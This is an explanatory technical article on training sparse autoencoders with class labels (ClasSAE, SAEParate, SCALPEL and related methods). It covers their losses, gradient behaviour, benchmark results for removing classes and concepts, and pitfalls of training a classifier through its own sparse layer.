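In the language of information retrieval, s_c measures precision. Let S be the set of selected latents and F_c the set with a claim on class c. With hard selections,

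s_c = |S ∩ F_c| / |S|

If "cat" has 40 latents and a photograph activates eight of them and no others, the score is 1. Recall would divide by |F_c| and give 8/40, or 0.2. A recall-based loss would push all 40 latents to activate on every photograph of a cat, including those for whiskers when the cat faces away from the camera. It would also favor inputs with more active latents.

### The agreement loss and where its gradient goes

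The basic loss is the negative score of the correct class, averaged over a batch of B inputs with labels y:

L_agr = −(1/B) Σ_x s_y(x)

ClasSAE adds this term, with a weight of 0.2, to the reconstruction error and a small auxiliary loss that discourages dead latents. Unlike SAEmnesia, ClasSAE trains everything in one stage.

The loss falls when the table assigns a class the latents that the encoder already selects for that class's inputs, so minimizing it changes Λ and κ. The loss also falls when the encoder selects latents already assigned to the input's class, so minimizing it changes the encoder too. Without this second effect, ClasSAE would label the dictionary without helping to shape it.

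Combining the score with the derivative of LapSum that Antczak and colleagues give shows what happens to each latent. For class c,

∂s_c/∂z_j = (g_j / L0) · (M_jc − average of M_ic near the threshold)

where g_j is the slope of ψ((z_j − t)/α), highest at the threshold, and the average weights each latent i by its own slope. The loss therefore raises a latent whose claim on the class is stronger than those of its competitors near the threshold, and lowers it if the claim is weaker.

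Suppose the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the example above are the values of four latents, and latents 1 and 3 belong to the correct class. At α = 1, the class score is (0.888 + 0.303)/2 = 0.60. Its gradient is 0.028 for latent 1, −0.076 for latent 2, 0.076 for latent 3 and −0.028 for latent 4. Following this gradient raises latent 3 the most, even though a hard top-2 would have left it out, and lowers latent 2, which doesn't belong to the class, by the same amount. The joint head in ClassifSAE can't pass a gradient to discarded latents in this way.

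In practice, the class signal acts almost only on latents very close to the threshold. Stępień and colleagues use α = 0.001, so the slope shrinks by a factor of e for every 0.001 between a latent and the threshold. ReLU also blocks the signal for any latent with a negative pre-activation value.

### Penalising the wrong classes

The basic loss rewards claims on the correct class but never penalises claims on other classes. Only the budget stops the table from linking everything to everything. By default, Stępień and colleagues therefore use a contrastive form, the cross-entropy of a softmax over all the scores:

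L_CE = −log [ e^(s_y/τ) / Σ_c e^(s_c/τ) ]

When τ is very large, this approaches the basic loss with the average score over all classes subtracted. A claim on a latent that every class selects equally often then doesn't reduce the loss, because it raises the correct score and the average by the same amount.

The contrastive form is close to this limit in the paper, because Stępień and colleagues set τ to 1. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so e^(s_c) lies between 1 and 2.72. With 1,000 classes, the loss is 6.91 if all the scores are equal and can fall no lower than 5.91. Even if "malamute" scored 1 and "toaster" scored 0 for a photograph of a husky, the loss would push "malamute" down only 2.72 times as hard as "toaster". A smaller τ would concentrate the penalty on the highest-scoring wrong classes.

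### Three ways of enforcing sparsity

ClasSAE has three variants. All three backpropagate the agreement loss through the soft weights p, but they differ in how they enforce sparsity and how the reconstruction error trains the encoder.

The hard variant uses ordinary BatchTopK with an average of 380 active latents per input, and only the active latents pass a reconstruction gradient back to the encoder. The soft-gradient variant produces the same code but treats it as p multiplied by z during the backward pass, so the reconstruction error can also influence which latents are selected. The L1 variant has no cutoff and adds an L1 penalty to the loss.

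The soft-gradient variant avoids a problem with using soft weights in the code itself. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) multiplied the latents by such weights during training and found that the SAE could encode information in latents with tiny but nonzero weights, so they had to switch to a hard top-k in the last phase of training. ClasSAE's decoder receives only the hard selection from the start, so the SAE can't pass information through latents that weren't selected.

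Stępień and colleagues recommend the hard variant as the best compromise. The soft-gradient variant reconstructs activations somewhat better, and the L1 variant predicts classes best.

### The best table for a fixed encoder

For the basic loss, it is possible to work out which table training should aim for. Let A_ic be the average of p_i(x)/L0(x) over the inputs of class c, which is latent i's average share of the selection in that class. If the N classes are equally common, the loss is

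L_agr = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_c M_ic A_ic

For a fixed encoder, the best table has claims at exactly the K largest values of A (Proposition 1 in the paper). Suppose there are three latents, two classes and a budget of four claims.

| Latent | Share in class A | Share in class B | Best claims | Budget k_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | A | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | A and B | 2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | B | 1 |

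The four largest shares are 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, so the loss is −(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.6)/2 = −0.9. If every latent had the same budget of 4/3, latents 1 and 3 would each have to place a third of a claim on a share of 0.1, and the lowest possible loss would be −0.83.

The proof has two steps. First, the softmax can produce any split of the budget into positive parts, and the soft top-k can produce any row of values between 0 and 1 with the right sum, so training can get arbitrarily close to any table whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to K. Second, the loss is linear in M, so moving part of a claim from a pair with a share of 0.1 to a pair with a share of 0.3 lowers the loss, as long as the second pair's entry is still below 1. The best table therefore fills the pairs with the largest shares first, until its entries add up to K.

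So a latent's budget should match the number of classes that use it substantially, and separating specialists from shared latents requires no extra loss. But the result also depends on K. With two claims in the example, latent 2 gets none, and with six, the loss reaches its minimum of −1 although the table doesn't show which latents belong to which classes. The paper reports results only for ρ = 40.

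The proposition also implies that a rare latent should lose all its claims, since its share is small in every class. Stępień and colleagues say they don't see this in practice. They suspect the shares keep changing while the encoder trains, so the table never reaches the theoretical optimum, but they aren't sure this is the full explanation.

A simpler design would skip the separate budgets and apply one soft top-k to all 16.4 million entries of Λ, which would have the same optimum by Proposition 1. Stępień and colleagues call this numerically impractical at their scale and did not test it. It may be feasible now with the solver from Antczak and colleagues, which processes ten million scores in 1.39 milliseconds and 100 million in 7.24 milliseconds. Its weights add up to the budget as precisely as the number format allows.

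### How the table relates to PMI

Proposition 2 connects the best table to pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often a latent fires on a class than overall. Assume that the selection is hard and that every input has exactly L active latents. Each active latent then has a share of 1/L, so

A_ic = P(i active | c) / L

By Proposition 1, a pair gets a claim if A_ic exceeds some cutoff ν that is the same for the whole table. Taking logarithms and subtracting log P(i active) from both sides gives

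PMI(i, c) > log(νL) − log P(i active)

This is a PMI rule with a stricter cutoff for rare latents. Stępień and colleagues present it as evidence that the learned table is a principled annotation.

However, P(i active) appears on both sides and cancels out. What remains is

P(i active | c) > νL

so the basic loss only asks how often a latent fires within the class. In the earlier example with 100 cats and 100 other photographs, latent A fired on every photograph and latent B on 80 cats and five others. With a cutoff of 50%, both would get a claim on "cat", even though A has a PMI of zero and carries no information about the class. The cutoff does exclude latent C, which fires on only four cats and had the highest PMI.

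The contrastive form handles this better. In the limit of a large τ, it compares a latent's share in the class with its average share over all classes, so assigning A to "cat" gains nothing and B ranks first. But neither proposition applies exactly to this form, because the loss is no longer linear in M. Stępień and colleagues report still seeing both specialists and widely shared latents with it.

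The assumption that L0 is constant also fails, because BatchTopK lets some inputs use more latents than others. When an image activates more latents, each one counts for less. Stępień and colleagues derive a correction, which is small if L0 varies little within each class and average L0 is similar across classes.

### Does the table hold on new images?

Stępień and colleagues trained ClasSAE on CLIP embeddings of ImageNet's training images. CLIP is a network that matches images with text. They then computed a PMI table on the validation images and compared it with M row by row. For SAEs without a learned table, the figures come from comparing PMI tables from the two sets of images, as described earlier. Each figure below is an average over five training runs.

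| SAE | Mean cosine similarity | Median cosine similarity | F1 of the claimed classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.195 | 0.000 | 0.176 |
| BatchTopK | 0.410 | 0.269 | 0.346 |
| L1 penalty | 0.555 | 0.848 | 0.682 |
| ClasSAE, soft-gradient | 0.822 | 0.827 | 0.807 |
| ClasSAE, hard | 0.847 | 0.850 | 0.851 |
| ClasSAE, L1 | 0.851 | 0.891 | 0.796 |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.009 |

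ClasSAE's associations between latents and classes carry over to new images. The version trained on randomly shuffled labels has the same architecture and losses, but its table of associations matches almost nothing in the validation images. The high scores of the other versions therefore come from real class structure.

The lead over ordinary SAEs is less certain, partly because Stępień and colleagues don't explain how they set the budgets k_i for SAEs that never learned any. They mention only the shared average of 40. The F1 score compares the top k_i classes in each row, so it needs a budget for every latent. If every latent got 40 classes, 39 of the places for a latent that responds to one breed of dog would go to weak associations, which would probably differ between training and validation images. The cosine similarity also depends on k_i, because the PMI tables drop entries below k_i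 divided by the number of latents. Read literally, this cutoff is close to zero and removes little more than the negative entries.

The other reason is dead latents. Many medians are exactly zero, which suggests that a latent that never fires on the validation images is given a similarity of zero. About a third of the L1 SAE's latents never fire, while all of ClasSAE's fire at least once. If dead latents count as zeros, the L1 SAE's remaining latents have an average similarity of about 0.83, roughly the same as soft-gradient ClasSAE. Having no dead latents is an advantage, which Stępień and colleagues attribute to each latent being associated with a class, but it is different from having more reliable associations.

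### Removing a class from the code

A good table should make it possible to edit one class without affecting others. Stępień and colleagues test this with targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, introduced as part of a benchmark for SAEs. It trains a separate yes-or-no probe for each class, finds the k latents most relevant to one class, and sets them to zero. The score is

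TPP = (accuracy lost by the probe for this class) − (average accuracy lost by the other probes)

averaged over the classes. If removing the latents for "cat" lowers the cat probe from 95% to 55% and the other probes from 95% to 93%, the score is 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38. A high score requires both completeness, meaning that the k latents hold most of the information about the class, and isolation, meaning that other classes don't depend on them. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a fall from perfect accuracy to guessing is a loss of 0.5.

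The test used 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The results depend almost entirely on how many latents the edit removes.

| SAE | 20 latents | 200 latents | 600 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.450 | 0.266 | 0.051 |
| L1 penalty | 0.428 | 0.465 | 0.432 |
| ClasSAE, soft-gradient | 0.082 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| ClasSAE, hard | 0.064 | 0.479 | 0.517 |
| ClasSAE, L1 | 0.011 | 0.394 | 0.474 |
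| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 0.453 | 0.272 | 0.052 |

With 20 latents removed, BatchTopK scores more than five times as high as soft-gradient ClasSAE. With 600 removed, ClasSAE scores 0.513, against 0.432 for the best ordinary SAE. The ClasSAE version with shuffled labels performs almost exactly like BatchTopK however many latents are removed, so the real labels cause both ClasSAE's lower score at 20 and its higher score at 600.

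Stępień and colleagues call the result at 20 an artifact of the choice of k, since ClasSAE needs more latents to represent a class. But the agreement loss itself encourages this. The score s_c is the fraction of selected latents that belong to the class, and about 380 latents are active on an image. If only 20 of them belonged to the correct class, the score would be about 0.05. The loss falls when most of the 380 belong to it, so training spreads the evidence for a class across many latents, and 20 is a small part of the roughly 655 that belong to an average class. ClassifSAE instead concentrates the evidence by making the joint head rely on a block of 20 latents.

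Which result matters more depends on whether a person will examine the latents or an automated edit will use them. Karvonen and colleagues focus on sets of 20 latents because a person can practically examine that many, and at that size training with labels made the SAE much worse. An automated edit can handle 600 latents as easily as 20, and at 600 ClasSAE erases the class more completely with less damage to the other classes. Even when each SAE uses its best set size, hard ClasSAE scores higher than the L1 SAE, 0.517 to 0.465.

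To avoid choosing k, Stępień and colleagues also tried a graded edit, which weakens each latent in proportion to its association with the class and to how strongly it fires on the input. With this edit, ClasSAE's variants score between 0.462 and 0.475, and the best ordinary SAE, which uses a learned threshold for each latent (JumpReLU), scores 0.453. ClasSAE reaches its scores with a weaker edit, whose total strength is between 23 and 34, compared with 87 for JumpReLU. But the edit uses ClasSAE's own learned table for ClasSAE and a PMI table for the other SAEs, so part of the advantage may come from the table rather than from a better encoder.

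*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found problems with TPP in tests on language models and on synthetic data whose true concepts are known. When the same SAE was evaluated with different random seeds, scores for small sets of latents varied by 16% to 39% of their average. Scores with 50 or more latents fell as an SAE trained for longer, so a barely trained SAE would score higher than a finished one. On the synthetic data, the score with ten latents had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well the dictionary matched the true concepts. That correlation rose to 0.60 with 500 latents, but the score's correlation with whether latents fired at the right times was negative for every number of latents tested. Chanin recommends against using TPP to compare SAEs.

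Random noise can't explain ClasSAE's results. The scores that varied so much in Chanin's test were close to zero, while the gap between BatchTopK and ClasSAE at 20 latents is 0.37, and ClasSAE's scores vary by less than 0.01 between training runs. The weak link between TPP scores and the true concepts is a bigger concern, because a high score shows that a class can be removed but is only weak evidence that the latents match real concepts. The comparison also covers only one level of sparsity, about 380 active latents. Karvonen and colleagues advise testing several levels between 20 and 200, because many scores change with sparsity. With fewer active latents, ClasSAE might concentrate a class in fewer latents and do better on small edits.

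### Making a shared classifier forget a class

TPP gives each class its own probe. In a further test, Stępień and colleagues trained one linear classifier for all the classes on the SAE's reconstructions and then applied the graded edit to make it forget a class. They repeated the edit after shuffling the association scores among the latents that had a nonzero score for that class. The main result is the difference between the two:

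(accuracy lost on the class with the correct scores) − (accuracy lost with the shuffled scores)

This difference is 0.803 to 0.816 for the three ClasSAE variants, 0.224 for the best ordinary SAE (again the one with an L1 penalty), and −0.284 for BatchTopK. The negative value means that the shuffled edit worked better than the correct one. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points with ClasSAE, compared with 5.5 for the L1 SAE and 7.5 for BatchTopK.

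ClasSAE's difference of 0.8 means that the correct edit removes most of the classifier's accuracy on the class, and it does so with little damage to the other classes. The low differences for other SAEs are harder to interpret, because Stępień and colleagues don't report the losses from the two edits separately. The TopK SAE's difference of exactly zero could mean that neither edit worked or that both erased the class completely. Complete erasure seems more likely, because the TopK SAE's edit was more than three times as strong as ClasSAE's and lowered accuracy on the other classes by 19.9 points.

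The shuffling may also have disrupted ClasSAE's scores more than an ordinary SAE's. In theory, a soft top-k never gives a weight of exactly zero. If latents with tiny weights counted as nonzero, shuffling would have moved strong scores onto latents unrelated to the class, which would make almost any edit fail. In an ordinary SAE, shuffling only rearranges scores among latents that have some positive association with the class.

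### Whole-image labels on image patches

ClasSAE can also work with labels that are much coarser than the activations. Stępień and colleagues trained a version on activations from the image network DINOv3, which produces one activation vector for each patch of an image. They gave every patch the label of the whole image, so a patch of grass in a photograph of a cat was labeled "cat".

Stępień and colleagues then looked at a photograph containing both a Siamese cat and a Staffordshire terrier. The latents belonging to each class fired on the matching animal. One of the cat's latents, with a budget of 1.0 class, marked the cat more sharply than another with a budget of 8.0, as one would expect if the second stands for something several classes share. The labels alone don't give the cat's location, but they do favor latents for features specific to a class. Grass appears in photographs of many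 classes, so linking a grass latent to any one of them helps little, while linking a latent for the cat's face to "Siamese cat" helps a lot. This example covers only one photograph and a few chosen latents, and they did not measure how often latents fire on the right region.

### What it costs to train

ClasSAE took about an hour to train on an Nvidia GH200 graphics chip, while every other SAE took less than ten minutes on the same chip. Stępień and colleagues say the soft top-k is the main bottleneck and expect it to limit the use of larger dictionaries and very large numbers of classes. Most of the time probably goes into ranking the 16,384 latents for every input, since the table needs only one update per training step.

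The faster solver could reduce this time. On a small batch of 16 rows with 4,096 scores each, Antczak and colleagues made LapSum 72.6 times as fast as a version that searches for the threshold step by step. The gain for ClasSAE would depend on which version it already uses, and the paper doesn't specify this. Even without a gain, an hour is fairly short for a dictionary of this size, and it replaces the separate step of matching latents to classes after training.

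## Making examples of one class share active latents

A loss can use class labels without linking any latent to a class. Such a loss compares the codes of two inputs and is lower when inputs of the same class have similar codes. Training then determines which latents each class uses, but the model does not record the result, whereas Stępień and colleagues learn a class matrix that does.

Three recent methods apply such losses to sparse codes. SAEParate edits an image generator, SCALPEL edits language models, and a form of variational sparse coding encodes small images without a backbone. None of them is applied to a classifier. The losses need only codes and labels, so they should also work on a classifier's activations, but these experiments don't show whether the latents would explain the classifier's decisions.

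### Comparing two codes

The usual starting point is the loss that Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues introduced in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) to train the dense features of image classifiers. It takes one input i from a batch as the anchor. Inputs with the same label are its positives, P(i), and all the others are its negatives. Applied to sparse codes, the loss is

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_p log [ e^(cos(z_i, z_p)/τ) / Σ_k e^(cos(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

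where p runs over the positives and k over every input in the batch except the anchor. The cosine is the dot product of two codes divided by their lengths, so it ignores how strongly a code is active overall.

Suppose an SAE has four latents. The first responds to fur, the second to whiskers, and the third to floppy ears, while the fourth is still unused. The anchor is a cat with code (2, 1, 0, 0), the positive is another cat with code (1, 2, 0, 0), and the negative is a dog with code (2, 0, 1, 0). The table shows how the loss at τ = 0.5 changes with the codes.

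| Codes | Cosine, cat and cat | Cosine, cat and dog | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Dog's fur moves to latent 4, giving (0, 0, 1, 2) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Second cat also changes to (2, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |

At first the anchor is as similar to the dog as to the other cat. Most of the improvement comes from moving the dog's fur to its own latent. The last step removes the difference between the two cats, after which no code can bring the loss lower.

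The temperature τ controls how much the loss concentrates on similar negatives. Each negative pushes the anchor away in proportion to its share of the sum over k. At τ = 0.5, a negative with a cosine of 0.8 pushes 1.2 times as hard as one with a cosine of 0.7. At τ = 0.07, the value in SAEParate, it pushes 4.2 times as hard.

### Why separate classes use separate latents

The dot product of two codes is a sum with one term per latent. If latents can't be negative, no term can cancel another, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. Two codes therefore have a cosine of zero exactly when they share no active latents. If latents could be negative, the codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) would also have a cosine of zero, even though they share both active latents.

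Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* that keeping codes non-negative also helps line up concepts with single latents. Rotating all the codes together leaves every cosine unchanged, so a contrastive loss on unrestricted codes doesn't favor this alignment. Most rotations of a sparse non-negative code produce negative entries, which ReLU rules out. When Wang and colleagues added a ReLU to the output of an image network trained with a contrastive loss, about 90% of the entries were zero for each image, and the images that activated a given entry came from the same class more often than without the ReLU.

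They also analyze a closely related loss, assuming that every input belongs to exactly one group and that positives always come from the same group. They prove that the ideal code then activates a single entry for each input, and that all inputs in a group share that entry. When the groups are the class labels, this code only repeats the label. The contrastive term pushes an SAE toward such a code, but the SAE can't reach it because it also has to reconstruct h.

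In the example, cats and dogs both have fur, but the lower loss requires two fur latents, one for each class. Whether classes can still share a latent for a common concept depends on which inputs the loss treats as negatives, and the three methods choose these differently.

### Several latents for one concept

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, designed SAEParate to remove concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the same 20 objects and 50 styles as SAEmnesia. They argue that assigning one latent to each concept, as SAEmnesia does, is too restrictive for detailed or composite concepts, whose meaning may be spread over several latents. SAEParate does not fix the number of latents per concept, and it treats every other concept as a negative.

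The SAE has 20,480 latents and encodes each image patch separately. To get one code per image, Kim and colleagues average the patch codes, giving more weight to patches that the generator's attention links to the concept's name in the prompt. Patches showing the bear therefore count for more than background patches. In a smaller training run, this weighting raised the success rate of object removal from 79.41% to 95.59%. Like SAEmnesia's assignment loss, the contrastive loss uses the codes as they are before TopK is applied.

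Kim and colleagues also added a hidden layer to the encoder because they expected a single layer to be too limited to separate the concepts. In the smaller run, a plain SAE removed objects in 58.14% of cases. Adding the contrastive loss raised this to 83.82%, and adding both the loss and the extra layer raised it to 95.59%. Adding only the extra layer to the plain SAE lowered the rate to 47.55%, so the gain depends on the labels.

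In the full experiment, SAEParate averages 95.12 for object removal, compared with 94.28 for the weight-editing method SalUn and 91.51 for SAEmnesia. SAeUron averages 89.96, well above the 82.29 that Cassano and colleagues reported for it. On these figures, SAEmnesia, which assigns latents to concepts, scores less than two points higher than SAeUron, which trains its SAE without labels.

SAEParate has a much larger lead when the task is to remove a combination, such as dogs in cartoon style, while keeping other dogs and other cartoons. It averages 94.52, against 65.72 for SalUn, 56.93 for SAeUron and 51.59 for SAEmnesia. SAEmnesia wasn't built for this task, so Kim and colleagues adapted it by giving each combination its own latent. SAEParate treats images that share only the object or only the style with the target as negatives and gives them four times the usual weight. The loss therefore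 pushes "dogs in cartoon style" and "flowers in cartoon style" apart, which helps remove one combination but discourages a general latent for cartoons.

Removing an object takes one to four latents, and the latents selected for different objects don't overlap in the main comparison, so the concepts are less spread out than SAEmnesia's criticism might suggest. But as with SAeUron, someone still has to find these latents after training, which SAEmnesia mostly avoids, and tune the edit for each object.

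Leaving the latents unassigned may help the SAE handle concepts missing from the labels. Kim and colleagues trained on half the styles, then tried to remove the other half, and succeeded in 72.60% of cases, compared with 51.00% for SAeUron. In a similar test, SAEmnesia gained only about two points over SAeUron.

Reconstruction gets somewhat worse. In the smaller run, the share of unexplained variance rose from 0.172 to 0.217, so FVE fell from about 0.83 to 0.78. Training the full SAE for objects took 46 hours on one Nvidia B200.

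### Separating a class only from the background

In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) present SCALPEL, which uses contrastive learning to make language models forget individual people. They first train three small models on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. Each author to be forgotten is a class. The positives are tokens from other texts about the same author, including paraphrases and translations, and the negatives come from texts about authors to keep and from general encyclopedic text. SCALPEL never contrasts two authors on the forget list with each other.

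An ordinary SAE may represent a single author poorly, since lowering its reconstruction error depends mainly on capturing directions with high variance. In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the three strongest directions of the background activations had 329 times the variance of the three strongest directions left in the forget activations after removing the background directions. The same problem could affect a classifier whose classes differ only in small details.

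SCALPEL's loss puts all the positives into one sum inside the logarithm:

L_i = −log [ A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻) ]

A⁺ is the sum of e^(cos/τ) over the positives, and A⁻ is the same sum over the negatives. Before taking the cosine, SCALPEL multiplies each latent by the length of its dictionary direction, so the SAE can't change the loss merely by rescaling a latent and its direction.

Khosla and colleagues had already compared essentially this form with the one used in SAEParate. Their ImageNet classifiers reached 67.4% accuracy with this form and 78.7% with SAEParate's. In SCALPEL's form, positives that are already close to the anchor pull hardest. At τ = 0.1, a positive with a cosine of 0.9 pulls about 3,000 times as hard as one with a cosine of 0.1. This makes it harder to make a class compact, but it may let an SAE keep several groups within one class, such as texts about an author's childhood and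 texts about their books.

Zehavi and colleagues prove that with p positives and n negatives, the loss can't fall below

log(1 + (n/p) e^(−1/τ))

It reaches this value only if the anchor has a cosine of 1 with every positive and 0 with every negative. With one positive and one negative at τ = 0.5, the value is 0.13, as shown in the last row of the table above. Codes near the minimum have nearly the same cosines. If τ is 0.1 and the ratio A⁻/A⁺ is at most 1.5 times its lowest possible value, the average cosine with the negatives is at most 0.05.

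The argument assumes that codes are non-negative, that the lengths of dictionary directions stay within fixed limits, and that the SAE can separate the author from the background with about the same reconstruction and sparsity loss. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because authors share a lot with the background, and separate latents for shared content may make the code less efficient. Zehavi and colleagues say their result describes what the loss favours and does not guarantee that training gets there.

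The full version of SCALPEL splits the code into one block for common content and one for content specific to the targets, and edits only the second. The table compares this version with simpler SAEs on Qwen. The cosine gap is the average similarity within an author minus the similarity to the background. Selectivity is a latent's mean activation on an author divided by its mean activation on the background, averaged over the top five latents. The margin is the average probability of correct answers on other questions minus the average on questions about the forgotten authors. The margin values come from the search for good training settings.

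| SAE | Cosine gap | Selectivity | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrastive loss | −0.01 | 1.9 | 0.073 |
| Contrastive loss, one block | 0.27 | 4.0 | 0.528 |
| SCALPEL, two blocks | 0.43 | 24.5 | 0.526 |

The contrastive loss makes an almost useless edit about as good as RMU, a method that changes the model's weights and reached a margin of 0.531. The second block makes the latents six times as selective but doesn't change the margin. The margins follow the same pattern in the two other language models. More selective latents may be easier to interpret, but beyond a certain point they didn't improve the edit.

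The same latents fired for several authors. Zehavi and colleagues see this as an advantage, since forgetting ten authors takes far fewer than 50 latents, but they warn that removing one author could affect another. Because the negatives come only from the background, a latent can also fit the loss perfectly by firing on every author to be forgotten and never on the background. Such a latent is even less useful, since it shows only that an author is on the forget list. With a classifier, contrasting each class only with a general background could likewise produce latents that don't distinguish between classes.

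### Matching which latents are active

*Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi, 2025) adds a loss to variational sparse coding that compares images from the same class and uses no negatives. Variational sparse coding is a generative model whose encoder gives each latent a probability γ of being active and a distribution for its value if it is. For every pair of images from the same class, the loss compares the two probabilities for each latent using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and adds up the results.

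If a latent has γ = 0.9 on one boot and 0.8 on another, the pair adds about 0.01 to the loss. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the pair adds 0.37. The loss doesn't depend on the latent's value, so two boots can share a latent for the heel and still differ in how prominent the heel is. A cosine loss would penalise many such differences.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, latent 28 is active for boots, sandals and sneakers, and raising its value makes the heel more prominent. Upper-body clothes share latent 10, which controls the garment's length. Boots and sneakers can share a heel latent because nothing in the loss separates them. SAEParate's loss would have discouraged this sharing if each type of shoe had been a class.

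On the handwritten digits of MNIST, latent 2 controls the thickness of the stroke in all ten classes, while latent 6 is active mainly for 4 and 9 and moves the point where their strokes cross. Even without labels, the original model had a latent for the size of the lower loop in 3 and 5, and another for rotation. The clearest change is that images of one class now activate the same latents more consistently. The evidence is mainly heat maps and series of decoded images, and a person still had to vary each latent to work out what it meant.

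### Differences within a class

All three losses reward similarity within a class, so they may remove differences that a user wants to see. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, analyse this for a linear model, using fluffy and non-fluffy cats and dogs. When a supervised contrastive loss very similar to Khosla's reaches its minimum, all training examples of a class have identical outputs. Fluffiness may still be recoverable on new examples, but the solution with the smallest weights loses it completely. In simulations, gradient descent first learned to separate fluffy from non-fluffy animals and later merged them.

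This collapse can be avoided. Xue and colleagues prove that the smallest-weight solution keeps the difference if the loss also includes an unsupervised contrastive term, which pulls together only altered copies of the same example. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives training settings that keep the variance within a class above zero, and its experiments agree with the theory. In an SAE, the reconstruction error probably gives similar protection, because the SAE also has to reconstruct fluffiness. But neither analysis covers this case, and SCALPEL's variance argument implies that reconstruction error would do little to protect a subtle difference.

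One SAEParate experiment comes close to testing this. Kim and colleagues labelled golden retrievers as one group and 13 other dog breeds as a second, so the loss pulled all 13 breeds together. After the edit, the generator produced no recognisable golden retrievers and kept the other breeds in 77.2% of cases, compared with 33.1% for SAeUron. But the edit adds the original reconstruction error back to the activation, so breed information missing from the code could still reach the generator. A more direct test would be to train a probe on the code alone and check whether it can tell the 13 breeds apart.

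## Training the classifier through its own sparse layer

ClassifSAE, ClasSAE and most of the other methods so far freeze the backbone. In a stronger form of joint training, the sparse code becomes part of the classifier. The backbone computes h, an encoder turns h into the code z, and a linear head computes the class scores from z alone. The classification loss updates every layer, including the backbone.

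When a classifier is trained through its own sparse layer, its class scores are a weighted sum of the active latents. The scores therefore depend on the latents by design, whereas post-hoc methods have to test for that dependence. But training can lower the loss in ways that don't improve the sparse code.

### What each loss does to the backbone

With a reconstruction term and a sparsity term, the loss is

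L = −log p_y + α‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Let U be the head's weights, p the vector of predicted probabilities, y the label as a vector with a single 1, and e the error h − ĥ. For the active latents, the gradient is

g_z = Uᵀ(p − y) − 2α W_decᵀ e + λ

Gradient descent moves the other way. The classification term raises latents that support the correct class, the reconstruction term raises latents whose dictionary directions point along the error, and the sparsity term lowers all of them. With a frozen backbone, this gradient stops at the encoder. Here it continues to h and on through all the earlier layers:

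g_h = W_encᵀ g_z + 2α e

The extra term 2αe appears because h is also the target of the reconstruction. The backbone can therefore lower the error by producing activations that the SAE already reconstructs well. In the example from the first section, h was (2, 1), its reconstruction was (1.96, 0.72), and the squared error was 0.08. With α = 1, the reconstruction gradient at h is (−0.32, 0.32). A step of size 0.1 moves h to (2.03, 0.97), and the error falls to 0.061 with no change to the SAE's weights. The classification loss penalizes such a change in h only if the change hurts the prediction, so information that doesn't help identify the class can disappear from h.

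A stop-gradient controls this. It leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass but blocks the gradient in the backward pass. Its effect depends on its position.

| Gradient blocked at | Reconstruction gradient at h in the example | What trains the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | (−0.32, 0.32) | All three losses |
| h as the reconstruction target | (−0.40, −0.24) | All three losses, through the encoder |
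| h in the reconstruction and sparsity terms | None | The classification loss |
| h in every term | None | Nothing |

If the gradient is blocked only through the target, the SAE loss still changes the backbone. In the example, the remaining gradient increases both entries of h because the reconstruction is too small. Blocking the gradient through h in both SAE terms prevents this, but then those terms no longer train the backbone to produce activations that are easy to reconstruct. Blocking the gradient through h everywhere freezes the backbone again.

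### Shrinking the activations

If the backbone's last layer makes h a tenth as large and the SAE's biases shrink by the same factor, every latent and the reconstruction also become a tenth as large. If the head's weights also grow tenfold, the class scores don't change.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation h | (2, 1) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| Code z | (1, 0, 1.2, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0.12, 0) |
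| Squared error | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| L1 norm of the code | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| Class scores and FVE | – | Unchanged |

The squared error has fallen a hundredfold, but the same latents are active in the same proportions, and the explanation is no better. The rescaling has the same effect as dividing α by 100 and λ by 10. If training continues to rescale h in this way, the network becomes an ordinary classifier whose SAE losses are too small to matter, while the training curves seem to show an excellent reconstruction. The same thing can happen if the next layer takes h as input instead of the code. A penalty on large weights in the next layer discourages the rescaling. A normalisation layer after h makes it easier, because the later layers are then unaffected by the scale of h.

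Freezing the backbone rules this out because the activations stay fixed. Sharma could therefore safely use plain squared error for the aircraft classifier, but it would not be safe if the backbone were also being trained.

One remedy is to divide the error by the variance of the activations, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained, or 1 − FVE. *FineScope* (2025) uses such a loss on a frozen language model to make errors comparable across layers. Shrinking h by a constant factor doesn't change this loss, but the backbone can still lower it by rescaling directions unevenly. Suppose h has two entries, each with a variance of 1, and the SAE reconstructs the first perfectly and the second not at all. The unexplained fraction is 0.5. If the backbone makes the first entry ten times as large, its variance becomes 100 and the unexplained fraction falls to 1/101, or about 0.01, while the SAE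 still misses the second entry completely. Normalising each entry of h separately would prevent this case.

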